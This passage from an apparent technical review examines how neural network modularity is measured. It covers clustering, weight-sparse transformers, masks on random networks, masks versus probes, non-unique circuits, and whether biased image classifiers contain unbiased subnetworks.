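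Rohin Shah, the newsletter's editor, asked whether modularity would become clearer in larger models and whether networks would still cluster well when divided into hundreds or thousands of groups. He also questioned the baseline, since a larger network offers more ways to find a good cut by chance. He was unsure how to interpret ResNet-50's score, which was one of the best in the paper. The shuffled score of 4.185 largely settles the question for ResNet-50. His question about scale is harder to answer from the paper, whose results already depend on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues looked for two groups instead of 12, none of their 40 pruned perceptrons passed the shuffle test.

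Shah also asked whether a network trained on random labels would be less modular. The memorisation experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that it would not be, as long as it can learn the labels.

### Separate groups with few links between them

Instead of searching for clusters, Béna and Goodman built them in, as two groups of neurons that each saw one digit. In the 2021 version of the experiment, each group had 100 neurons, and the researchers measured specialisation in three ways:

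- They froze the network and retrained only its final connections to recognise one of the digits from a single group's activity. That activity first had to pass through a bottleneck of five neurons. Without the bottleneck, retraining worked very well even when the group's own weights were random.
- They trained a weight mask to recognise one digit and counted how many of the kept weights lay in each group.
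- They varied one digit while holding the other constant and measured how similar a group's activity remained.

Each method gives a group one score for its own digit and one for the other, and the researchers combined them as

$$\text{specialisation}=\frac{\text{own}-\text{other}}{\text{own}+\text{other}}.$$

For example, if a group contains 75% of the weights in its own digit's mask and 25% of those in the other digit's mask, its specialisation is 0.5.

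By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible links between the groups remained (fewer than 100 out of 10,000 in each direction). The mask measure rose earlier but was still low until about 11% of the links remained. It had a slight advantage because the researchers had chosen the size of the masks so that they would lie entirely in the correct group at the most extreme sparsity. Still, all three measures showed strong specialisation only at extreme sparsity, and they are very different, so the result is unlikely to depend on the choice of measure.

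In the journal version, published in 2025, Béna and Goodman replaced the masks with a test that switches off one group. The general pattern was the same, but additional experiments showed that specialisation declined when the two digits were often equal, since each group could then learn about one digit from the other. Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single example. With many links between the groups, each group specialised in its own digit at first, but became less specialised as soon as they began to communicate. A weight mask would not show this change, because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step.

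The researchers measured specialisation only in the two groups they had built. They acknowledge that a network might have specialised parts that span both groups, which this measurement would miss.

The first two layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, are separated more completely, into two branches with no links between them. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Voss and colleagues found that one branch tends to detect black-and-white edges and the other colours. The same division appeared after retraining, even on a different set of photographs. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding, since having no links is the extreme end of their scale.

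In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, groups of neurons trained to share less information developed different functions before their connections separated. If that order is typical, dividing the connections first may be an inefficient way to produce functional modules.

### Training for modularity

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, began by clustering ordinary networks and concluded that the clusters were too entangled to study separately. They used a simpler measure than the n-cut, the share of a layer's squared weights that lie within clusters:

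$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two clusters gave a *C* of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. The reported results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, are similar.

The researchers then trained networks both to perform their task and to increase *C*. They assigned neighbouring neurons to groups of equal size, without first looking for natural clusters, and training weakened the weights between groups. A small Transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) solved the task completely with almost no weight between its groups.

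A high *C* doesn't guarantee that the clusters are independent. Because the measure squares the weights, a hundred links of strength 0.1 count only as much as one link of strength 1, but together they can carry ten times as strong a signal. Golechha and colleagues therefore tested the four clusters in a CIFAR-10 network. They ran the network with only one cluster switched on, to see what it could do alone, and then with only that cluster switched off, to see what the others could do without it. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks.

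These results are much closer to functional modules than anything clustering found in ordinary networks. However, accuracy on deer photographs alone doesn't show that a cluster recognises deer, because a cluster that labelled every image "deer" would score 100% on those photographs. One would also need to know how often the cluster labels other images "deer".

The researchers trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and divided parts of each layer into four clusters. Most of the modular model's correct predictions needed only one or two clusters, while a large share of an ordinarily trained model's correct predictions needed three or four. This is evidence of separation but doesn't show what each cluster does. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* found that enforced clusters don't always take on meaningful roles.

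### Transformers with very few connections

Another approach is to remove most of a network's connections during training, so that training determines which ones remain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

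To find the circuit for a task, they trained masks over individual neurons and channels, the separate numbers that a model's parts read and write, and replaced each removed part with its average activity. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model still performed a task when everything outside the circuit was removed, but its performance was severely impaired when only the circuit was removed.

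One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head then copies that information to the end of the text. The four main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, so even this circuit isn't isolated.

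A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and selects two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Because the average depends on the length of the text, a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one. Two opening brackets in 40 symbols give an average of 0.05, while one opening bracket in 10 symbols gives 0.1.

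Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with all its parts in place. They also made it add an extra bracket to a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. Knowing how the part works let them predict how the whole model would behave on unfamiliar inputs, which is the kind of explanation a functional module ought to provide.

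It is also a favourable example, because the researchers hand-picked the three circuits for their apparent simplicity. Each took about a day of work. In more complex tasks, many neurons still served several purposes. Small circuits can also overlap, since two tasks could use the same few neurons.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable ordinary models. With a fixed number of parameters, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both prediction and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

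Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with learned translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. A second test had a weaker effect, and they describe this work as preliminary.

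*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights and found an understandable role for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models.

### Does modularity cause generalisation?

One argument on AI alignment forums, which connects several of these findings, is that regularisation causes modularity and modularity causes generalisation. Regularisation means changes to training, such as dropout or a penalty on weights, that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. If the argument is right, standard training methods already produce modular networks, which is partly why those networks generalise.

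The argument draws on research in evolutionary biology. Kashtan and Alon evolved networks while switching the goal between tasks built from the same subtasks, and modular networks emerged. Clune, Mouret and Lipson argued in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) that modularity can evolve even when the goal stays the same. In their simulations, selection for lower connection costs was enough to produce it. They suggest that this selection could create the first modularity, because selection for adaptability can't favour modular networks until some modularity exists.

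*The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), a review, describes experiments in which the main task for evolved networks was to detect objects on the left and right sides of an artificial retina and report, for example, whether there was an object on either side. Networks evolved with a penalty on connections were more modular and performed better. When the goal changed from "left or right" to "left and right", or the reverse, they needed 12 generations to adapt, compared with 222 for networks evolved without the penalty.

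There is decent evidence that regularisation can cause modularity, depending on the kind. Dropout made Filan and colleagues' perceptrons more clusterable, while an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, made them much less clusterable than their shuffled versions. But a similar penalty increased functional specialisation in Shi and colleagues' networks, and even a weak one had some effect in the deeper layers. *Growing Brains* (2023) assigned neurons positions in space and penalised long connections between them, and neurons with similar functions ended up close together. However, Béna and Goodman point out that work on spatial networks of this kind has needed an extra optimisation technique as well as the connection penalty.

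The second link, from modularity to generalisation, is much weaker. The networks in the retina experiment adapted quickly to a new task, but they continued to evolve after the goal changed, so the experiment didn't test whether they could perform well on unfamiliar data without further training. Regularisation could also improve generalisation directly and produce modularity as a side effect.

Separating these possibilities requires changing modularity without changing the regularisation. Filan and colleagues came close in one experiment. Before training, they randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, strengthened the weights within groups and weakened those between them. They then trained the networks as usual. In pruned networks trained on digits, this reduced the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, a far larger change than dropout produced, but accuracy on new digits went from 98.4%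 to 98.3%. On clothing, accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.3%. Greater structural modularity therefore didn't improve ordinary generalisation. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so modularity could still help on unfamiliar data.

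## Whether a mask finds a function or creates one

Mask experiments usually treat a subnetwork that performs a function as evidence that the trained network contains a module for it. This inference is safe only if mask training selects weights that already perform the function. Experiments on untrained networks show that mask training can also build a function from weights that never performed it, so a successful mask may be better evidence of what mask training can do than of what the trained network contains.

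### Masks on untrained networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, concluded that masking is a form of training while studying why winning tickets train so well. Frankle and Carbin's procedure prunes the weights that are smallest after training. Many of those weights shrank during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. To test whether this mattered, Zhou and colleagues froze the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero, and the networks generally did worse. They then set a pruned weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero during training, and froze the other pruned weights at their initial values. This worked as well as the original procedure at low pruning rates and better at high ones.

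If a mask can create a function, it should improve a network whose weights have never been trained. An untrained classifier of handwritten digits gets about 10% right by chance. A mask taken from the trained version of the same network raised its accuracy to nearly 40%, and a mask that favoured weights whose sign had not changed during training raised it to about 80%.

Zhou and colleagues also trained masks directly on frozen random weights, learning a keep probability for each weight, much as Csordás and colleagues later did on trained networks. The masked networks averaged 95.3% accuracy on digits and 65.3% on CIFAR-10 in the deepest network tested, while ordinary training of the weights gave 97.7% and 78.3%. Accuracy rose to 98.0% and 76.5%, close to ordinary training, when they gave all the weights in a layer the same magnitude and scaled up the kept weights to compensate for the removed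 ones. The results without rescaling are the fairer comparison for the modularity experiments, whose masks cannot rescale weights, but they are still far above chance.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) extended the result to ImageNet. They gave every weight a score, kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer, and trained only the scores. In a random Wide ResNet-50, this produced a subnetwork with 73.3% accuracy. A trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the subnetwork, also gets 73.3%, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 gets 78.1%. The subnetwork's weights had equal magnitudes and random signs. Using weights drawn from a normal distribution instead lowered accuracy to 67.95%.

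### Why random networks contain working subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues explain this with a counting argument. If a given subnetwork of a random network has a tiny probability *q* of matching a trained network, and there are *S* subnetworks, the probability that none of them matches is roughly

$$(1-q)^S.$$

If each subnetwork has a one-in-a-million chance of performing well, the chance that none of ten million does is about 0.005%. A wide network has far more than ten million subnetworks. In small networks on CIFAR-10, masks that kept between 30% and 70% of the weights worked best, and the number of possible masks is greatest at 50%. The probability calculation gives only an intuition, because it treats the subnetworks as independent when they overlap.

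Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, supplied a proof. Their theorem concerns networks whose neurons apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take any target network *F* with *d* inputs, *l* layers and *n* neurons per layer. Its weights must be bounded: no layer may lengthen the vector it receives, and no single weight may exceed one over the square root of the number of inputs to its layer. Now take a random network *G* with 2*l* layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If *G* is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a mask that turns it into a subnetwork $\tilde G$ with

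$$\sup_{\|x\|\le 1}\left|\tilde G(x)-F(x)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

The subnetwork's output is within ε of the target's for every input vector of length 1 or less. The required width grows as a polynomial in *d*, *n*, *l*, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The subnetwork keeps as many weights as the target has, up to a constant factor.

The proof builds each target weight out of pairs of random weights. Suppose the target multiplies an input *x* by 0.6. The random network has an extra middle layer, where a neuron with incoming weight *W* and outgoing weight *u* contributes *u* · max(*Wx*, 0). With *W* = 0.75 and *u* = 0.8, the contribution is 0.6*x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise. A second neuron with *W* = −0.75 and *u* = −0.8 contributes 0.6*x* when *x* is negative and zero otherwise. Keeping both neurons gives 0.6*x* for any input.

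A random network is unlikely to contain exactly these values, but the mask can keep any neuron in the middle layer. About one neuron in 390 has two positive weights whose product is within 0.01 of 0.6. Among 2,000 neurons, the chance of finding at least one is about 99.4%, and the chance is the same for the negative pair. Repeating this for every weight reproduces the target. Each target layer requires two random layers, so the random network must be twice as deep.

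A mask can also keep several paths whose weight products add up to the desired value, which offers many more combinations. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) uses this to show that the random network needs only a logarithmic surplus of parameters, rather than a polynomial one.

So a large enough random network contains an adder, a multiplier and a digit classifier, none of which it has learned. The existence of a suitable mask is therefore no evidence of what a particular network has learned. It is less clear how often a search will find such masks. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best mask for every distribution of inputs. But gradient descent did find good masks in the image experiments.

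Masks that remove whole neurons have less power to create functions than masks that remove individual weights. Malach and colleagues proved that choosing neurons in a random network with one hidden layer is equivalent to training only the output weights. Neither method can efficiently reproduce even a single ReLU neuron, but masking individual weights can. The finer resolution of a weight mask lets it separate functions within the same neuron, but also gives it more room to create new ones.

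### Do masked layers still work with unmasked ones?

Csordás and colleagues ran their check on the SCAN Transformer because of the results on random networks. They masked only the early layers or only the late layers. If a mask had assembled a new computation, the masked early layers would probably produce intermediate results in a format that the original later layers could not use. In a random network, this test would probably fail, because the unmasked half has never learned to use the other half's output.

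The researchers tried this on the SCAN Transformer, the small CIFAR-10 network and four arithmetic networks. Accuracy fell only a little, except when they masked the early layers of a large feedforward network for double addition, which had 2,000 units per layer. Even that network did much better than chance, which is 1 in 10,000 for getting both sums right. Csordás and colleagues suspect that this oversized network combines several parallel pathways to the answer. Masking the early layers would cut some of these pathways in half, and the remaining halves would add errors to the output. A network with 800 units per layer on the same task behaved like the others, which fits this explanation.

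The check is good evidence that the masks usually preserve the network's own intermediate formats, but a pathway that the full network doesn't rely on could also have compatible formats.

Csordás and colleagues also give three reasons why trained networks should differ from random ones. Training tunes the subnetworks to the task, which probably leaves fewer that do something radically different. The target tasks come from the training data, so the easiest way to get high accuracy is to select the weights that already work. Finally, masks on random networks did worse as the task became harder, and some of the tasks Csordás and colleagues tested were considerably harder than recognising digits.

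The argument from difficulty is the weakest, since Ramanujan and colleagues got good results on ImageNet by using larger networks. The argument from the training data is better, but it leaves out the penalty for keeping weights. If a small accidental subnetwork performs the task as well as the large one the network normally uses, the penalty favours the accidental one.

Evidence varies on how rare such accidents are in trained networks. Wei and colleagues' vowel masks reached most of their accuracy even on a random speech model, while Béna and Goodman's masks did substantially better on trained networks.

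### Masks compared with probes

Probing, an older method, has the same problem. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If it succeeds, the network may represent the property, or the probe may have learned the task on its own. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, proposed masks as a better method because a mask can only remove parts of the network, not add new layers.

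They compared the two on BERT, a language model, and on two randomised versions of it. One version kept the trained word representations and randomised everything after them. The other was random throughout. The probe was a perceptron with one hidden layer, the masks removed whole neurons, and both methods also trained a final classifier. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, identifying grammatical relations between words (dependency parsing), and finding names of people, places and organisations. These are the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

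| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Trained words, random layers | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | Probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing | Probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | Probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

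Cao and colleagues say in their abstract that masks score higher on trained models and lower on random ones. The result for trained models holds on all three tasks. The result for random models doesn't hold for parts of speech, where the mask scores slightly higher on both of them. Dependency parsing with random layers is close to a tie.

However, the difference between the scores on trained and random models is more informative than either score alone, and it is larger for the mask than for the probe in all six comparisons. In dependency parsing, for example, randomising the layers lowers the mask's score by about 33 points and the probe's by about 23. A high score on a random model also doesn't always mean the method is flawed. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so many can be tagged correctly from the trained word representations alone.

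Cao and colleagues also limited how much each method could learn, measured by the number of bits needed to store its trained parameters. For the mask, they made groups of weights share a single entry, down to one entry for each of BERT's 72 main weight matrices. Even this 72-bit mask did well on part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, while the probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. A mask this small can do little to create a new function, although the final classifier could still learn something.

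The positions of the kept weights also suggest that the masks found something training had put there. In trained BERT, the subnetwork for parts of speech was concentrated in the earliest layers, followed by those for dependency parsing and names, which matches the findings of earlier probing studies. In the model with random layers, the kept weights were spread evenly.

This is encouraging for masks in general, but the experiments in the table removed whole neurons. A mask over individual weights has many more bits to train, so it needs its own comparison with random networks.

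### A subnetwork can suffice without being necessary

A subnetwork is sufficient for a function if it can perform the function alone, and necessary if the rest of the network can't perform the function without it. Suppose a network contains two adders and averages their outputs. Each adder is sufficient but not necessary, and the full network uses both. A mask trained with a penalty on its size tends to keep one adder and discard the other.

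Something like this seems to happen in the double-addition networks, which compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden-layer weights that the mask for one sum had kept. With the full-task mask on the input and output layers, accuracy on that sum was between 7% and 42%, depending on the network. With those layers unmasked, accuracy was around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. So the hidden layers contain at least one other way of computing that sum, which depends on input or output connections that the full-task mask had removed.

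Csordás and colleagues describe this as an ensemble of subnetworks that can each solve the problem, and say they don't know why it appears only in this setting. A low score after removal can therefore depend on what else is missing, and the mask for a sum doesn't mark the only place where the network can compute it.

Redundancy also complicates their evidence against reuse. If a network had two adders that could each compute either sum, the mask for *a* + *b* might select one and the mask for *c* + *d* the other, so the masks would overlap little. But the two masks should then sometimes select the same adder, and Csordás and colleagues report low overlap throughout. Separate adders for each sum, with spare copies, remain the more likely explanation.

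### How many subnetworks fit the same behaviour?

In very small networks, one can count the alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit, meaning every selection of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. Eighty-five of them computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

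Each circuit also had several possible interpretations. A network can compute XOR as "*a* or *b*, but not both", as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", or by many longer formulas. Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate that fitted its activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

A stricter method starts with a formula and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate results. It tests them by replacing their activity with their activity on a different input and checking whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Two different formulas passed this test perfectly in the same network, with 159 ways in total to match them to its neurons. Therefore, even experiments that intervene on a network's internal activity may not identify a single algorithm.

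Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. These counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

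The totals probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, because a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two. But choosing the smallest circuit is not a satisfactory solution. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and ask why one extra neuron should disqualify a different explanation.

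A larger test, on a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, gave a similar result. A search of only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209.

Chen and colleagues' nearly disjoint subnetworks in GPT-2 show that the problem isn't limited to toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones, which suggests that their number varies from one answer to the next within the same model.

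*Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task the same but varied how common the input words were, and found circuits with different structures that implemented the same computation. Two masks with little overlap may therefore represent the same algorithm.

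Networks with equal accuracy can also differ in structure. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had all learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of hidden units that carried this information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Méloux and colleagues note that, when there are several valid explanations, one could take a pragmatic view and accept any that allows useful predictions or control. One sufficient subnetwork is enough to show that a network contains a functional module, provided that mask training didn't create it. Having several valid explanations is a more serious problem for claims about where a function is located or how much two functions overlap, because the answer may depend on which subnetwork the search happened to find.

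### Is a single weight the right unit?

A mask can only isolate functions that correspond to a selection of whole weights. Csordás and colleagues chose weights over neurons because several functions can pass through one neuron, but several functions can also depend on the same weight. Suppose a layer turns inputs *a* and *b* into outputs 2*a* and 2*b*. Its weight matrix can be written as a sum of two components:

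$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component sends *a* + *b* to both outputs. The second sends *a* − *b* to the first output and *b* − *a* to the second. If every input has either *a* = *b* or *a* = −*b*, only one component is active at a time, so it makes sense to treat them as two functions. A weight mask can't separate them, because each function uses both nonzero weights.

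Using smaller units doesn't solve this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits built from individual neurons are specific to their tasks but vary too much between examples of the same task to describe the task as a whole. The difficulty may come from the kind of unit as well as its size.

Parameter decomposition tries to learn the units as well as the masks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into simple components that add up to the original. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes to one direction in its output, like the two in the example. For every input, the method also learns an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each component *c*, and multiplies the component by

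$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays in full. One with an importance of 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. Training requires the network's output to stay the same under these random changes and penalises importance, so that each input depends on as few components as possible.

This guards against some of the ways a mask can create a function. The components must add up to the original weights, so the method can't produce a network that differs from the trained one. The output must also survive many partial removals of the supposedly unimportant components, while an ordinary mask only has to work with everything else removed. A subnetwork that worked only because the mask had removed a competing pathway would fail this test, since that pathway would often be partly present.

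But learning the components introduces a new ambiguity, because the right decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights. In the example, if only *a* or only *b* were nonzero in each input, the two original weights would be the better components, even though the matrix would be the same. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they knew in advance. That is the right place to start, but it doesn't show how well the method identifies unknown mechanisms in large networks.

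### Controls for a mask study

No single test rules out all of these alternatives, but a researcher who wants to show that a mask has found a function could combine several:

1. Train the same kind of mask on random networks with the same architecture, and tune its settings separately for them, which Lepori and colleagues did not do. The result to report is the difference in accuracy, not just the score on the trained network.
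2. Choose a target task that the full network already performs. An oracle subnetwork, which is chosen with the help of data from the test distribution, may owe part of its accuracy to those data.
3. Mask only some of the layers and check that they still work with the others.
4. Remove the subnetwork from the full network, and compare the damage with that from removing equally many random weights in the same layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used random sets of matching size in this way for larger components. If the function survives, look for a second subnetwork before concluding that the first was irrelevant.
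5. Repeat the search with different random seeds and with different but equivalent examples. An overlap between two functions means little unless it differs from the overlap between repeated masks for one function.
6. Replace the removed parts with something other than zero as well. In one of the studies in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with activity from other inputs gave completely opposed verdicts on the same neurons.

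A subnetwork could pass all of these tests yet contribute little to the full network's answers, so a claim about how the full network behaves needs further evidence. Gao and colleagues provided it for their bracket-counting circuit by using the circuit to predict which inputs the full model would get wrong. For an image classifier with a supposed shape module, the equivalent would be to use the module to predict which unfamiliar photographs the unmasked classifier will mislabel, and then check.

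## The claim that biased image classifiers contain unbiased subnetworks

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, trained weight masks on image classifiers that had learned to rely on a spurious feature. They claim that such a classifier still contains an unbiased subnetwork that recognises objects by their shape. They also claim that some subnetworks, trained alone from their original starting values, generalise better than the full network. These claims need different evidence because the first is about what a trained network contains and the second is about what training can produce.

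### One invariant feature against many spurious ones

The idea comes from a linear classifier. The label and all the features are either +1 or −1, and one invariant feature always equals the label. Each of *D* other, spurious features equals the label with probability *p* in training but only 1/2 after the distribution shifts. According to Zhang and colleagues' proposition, when *D* is large, a sparse classifier and a regular one perform about equally well on the training distribution, but the sparse one does much better after the shift.

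Suppose there are 25 spurious features, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A classifier that ignores the invariant feature and follows the majority of the spurious ones fails only when at least 13 of them are wrong at once:

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{25-k}\approx 1.6\times 10^{-7}.$$

That is about 1.6 errors in ten million examples. After the shift, each spurious feature is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the majority is wrong 50% of the time. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature is always right, both before and after the shift, but no ordinary training set is large enough to reveal the difference between the two classifiers.

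Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a bound for any number of features. If *p* is at least 1/2 + *c*/2, then on average at least that share of the spurious features is right. The majority fails only if the share falls short of this average by *c*/2 or more. The inequality limits the probability of a shortfall of *t* to $\exp(-2Dt^2)$, and setting *t* = *c*/2 gives

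$$P(\text{error})\le \exp\left(-\frac{c^2D}{2}\right).$$

With *p* = 0.9, *c* is 0.8 and the bound is $e^{-8}$, or about one error in 3,000. The bound is far above the exact figure, but it shows that the training error shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features.

Training chooses the spurious features over the perfect one because gradient descent on the usual classification loss favours a large margin. The margin is the distance between the decision boundary and the closest training example. The invariant feature alone gives a margin of 1. The 25 spurious features can give a larger margin, even with each weight set to 1/5 so that the weight vector also has length 1. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the worst example typically has eight or nine misleading features. With eight, its score is (17 − 8)/5, so the margin is 1.8.

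The classifier with the largest margin uses both the invariant feature and the spurious ones. If it weights all the spurious features equally, each gets 0.36 times the weight of the invariant one. After the shift, it misclassifies an example whenever 14 or more of the 25 spurious features are wrong, which happens 34.5% of the time. Removing the 25 spurious weights would reduce the error to zero.

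Zhang and colleagues point out in their slides that an earlier method by Peters and colleagues does the equivalent for linear models. It uses only a subset of the inputs, which amounts to setting the weights on the others to zero. In a deep network, no weight belongs to a single feature, so Zhang and colleagues search for the mask instead.

The example only partly applies to their experiments, because the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. All the pixels of a red digit are red, so if one is misleading, the rest are too, and a majority vote among them is no more reliable than a single pixel. Colour in an image is therefore closer to one spurious feature than to 25, and a network probably relies on it because it is easy to learn. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) describe this mechanism in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, where dominant simple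 correlations make a network rely less on complex features that would have generalised better.

### Coloured digits and a mask for shape

The main dataset of Zhang and colleagues, FullColoredMNIST, assigns a colour to each of its ten classes of handwritten digits. A bias coefficient sets how closely colour follows class. At 1.0, every digit has the colour of its class, and at 0, colours are random. The training data come from two environments with coefficients of 1.0 and 0.9, and the test data have a coefficient of 0. If the two training environments are the same size, a classifier that uses only colour will be right about 95% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

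The network trained with ERM reached 98.10% in training and 57.75% in the test. It is clearly biased, since ERM on data with random colours gave 99.03%, but it also clearly uses shape. Suppose shape decides some of its answers, always correctly, and colour decides the rest, which are right 10% of the time by chance. Shape would then have to decide about 53% of the answers to produce the test score.

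The researchers looked for an unbiased subnetwork by freezing the trained network and learning a mask on images from the test distribution. Colour does not predict the label in these images, so the mask can reduce the error only by keeping weights that help to recognise shape. The resulting subnetwork recognised digits well, and the researchers conclude that biased models contain unbiased functional subnetworks. They add that the kept weights look consistent with the linear proposition's assumption that the invariant feature has few dimensions.

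This conclusion is less certain because the mask was trained on images from the test distribution, in which digits are randomly coloured. Masking can make even a network with random weights recognise digits, so training the mask could have created some of the shape recognition. Training masks on untrained networks in the same way would show how much.

The full network's score is better evidence. A network that gets 57.75% of randomly coloured digits right must have learned a good deal about shape, regardless of the mask results. So it is not very surprising that removing some weights makes its answers depend more on shape. The claim would be more striking if it held for a network that had learned to ignore shape, but *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) extracted a subnetwork with only 15.7% accuracy from a digit classifier that scored 10.0%.

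### The functional lottery ticket hypothesis

A mask applied after training can only select from what the network has learned. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the right subnetwork would also learn better. Their functional lottery ticket hypothesis states that a randomly initialised dense network contains a subnetwork that, trained alone, achieves better out-of-distribution performance on a given function than the full network does after the same number of training steps. If $w_0$ stands for the initial weights and $A(w)$ for the test accuracy after training from *w* on the biased data, the hypothesis is that there is a mask *m* with

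$$A(m\odot w_0) > A(w_0),$$

where $m\odot w_0$ means multiplying each initial weight by its mask entry.

The researchers call this stronger than the original lottery ticket hypothesis, because the subnetwork has to outperform the full network instead of matching it. But the claim that such a subnetwork exists is still weak, because there are an enormous number of possible masks, only one has to do slightly better, and the full network's test accuracy already varies by almost two points between runs. The interesting questions are how large the improvement is and whether anyone can find the mask without seeing the test distribution.

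In an earlier paper, *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) took winning tickets found in one domain and retrained them in a dissimilar one. They concluded that these subnetworks do not simply overfit to the domain in which they were found. But the subnetworks could learn from the new domain during retraining, whereas the functional hypothesis allows training only on the original, biased data.

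To estimate the best possible result, Zhang and colleagues built an oracle subnetwork. They trained the full network on the biased data, learned a mask on one part of the test-distribution data, reset the kept weights to their initial values, and trained them on the biased data again. They then measured accuracy on test-distribution images they had not used to learn the mask.

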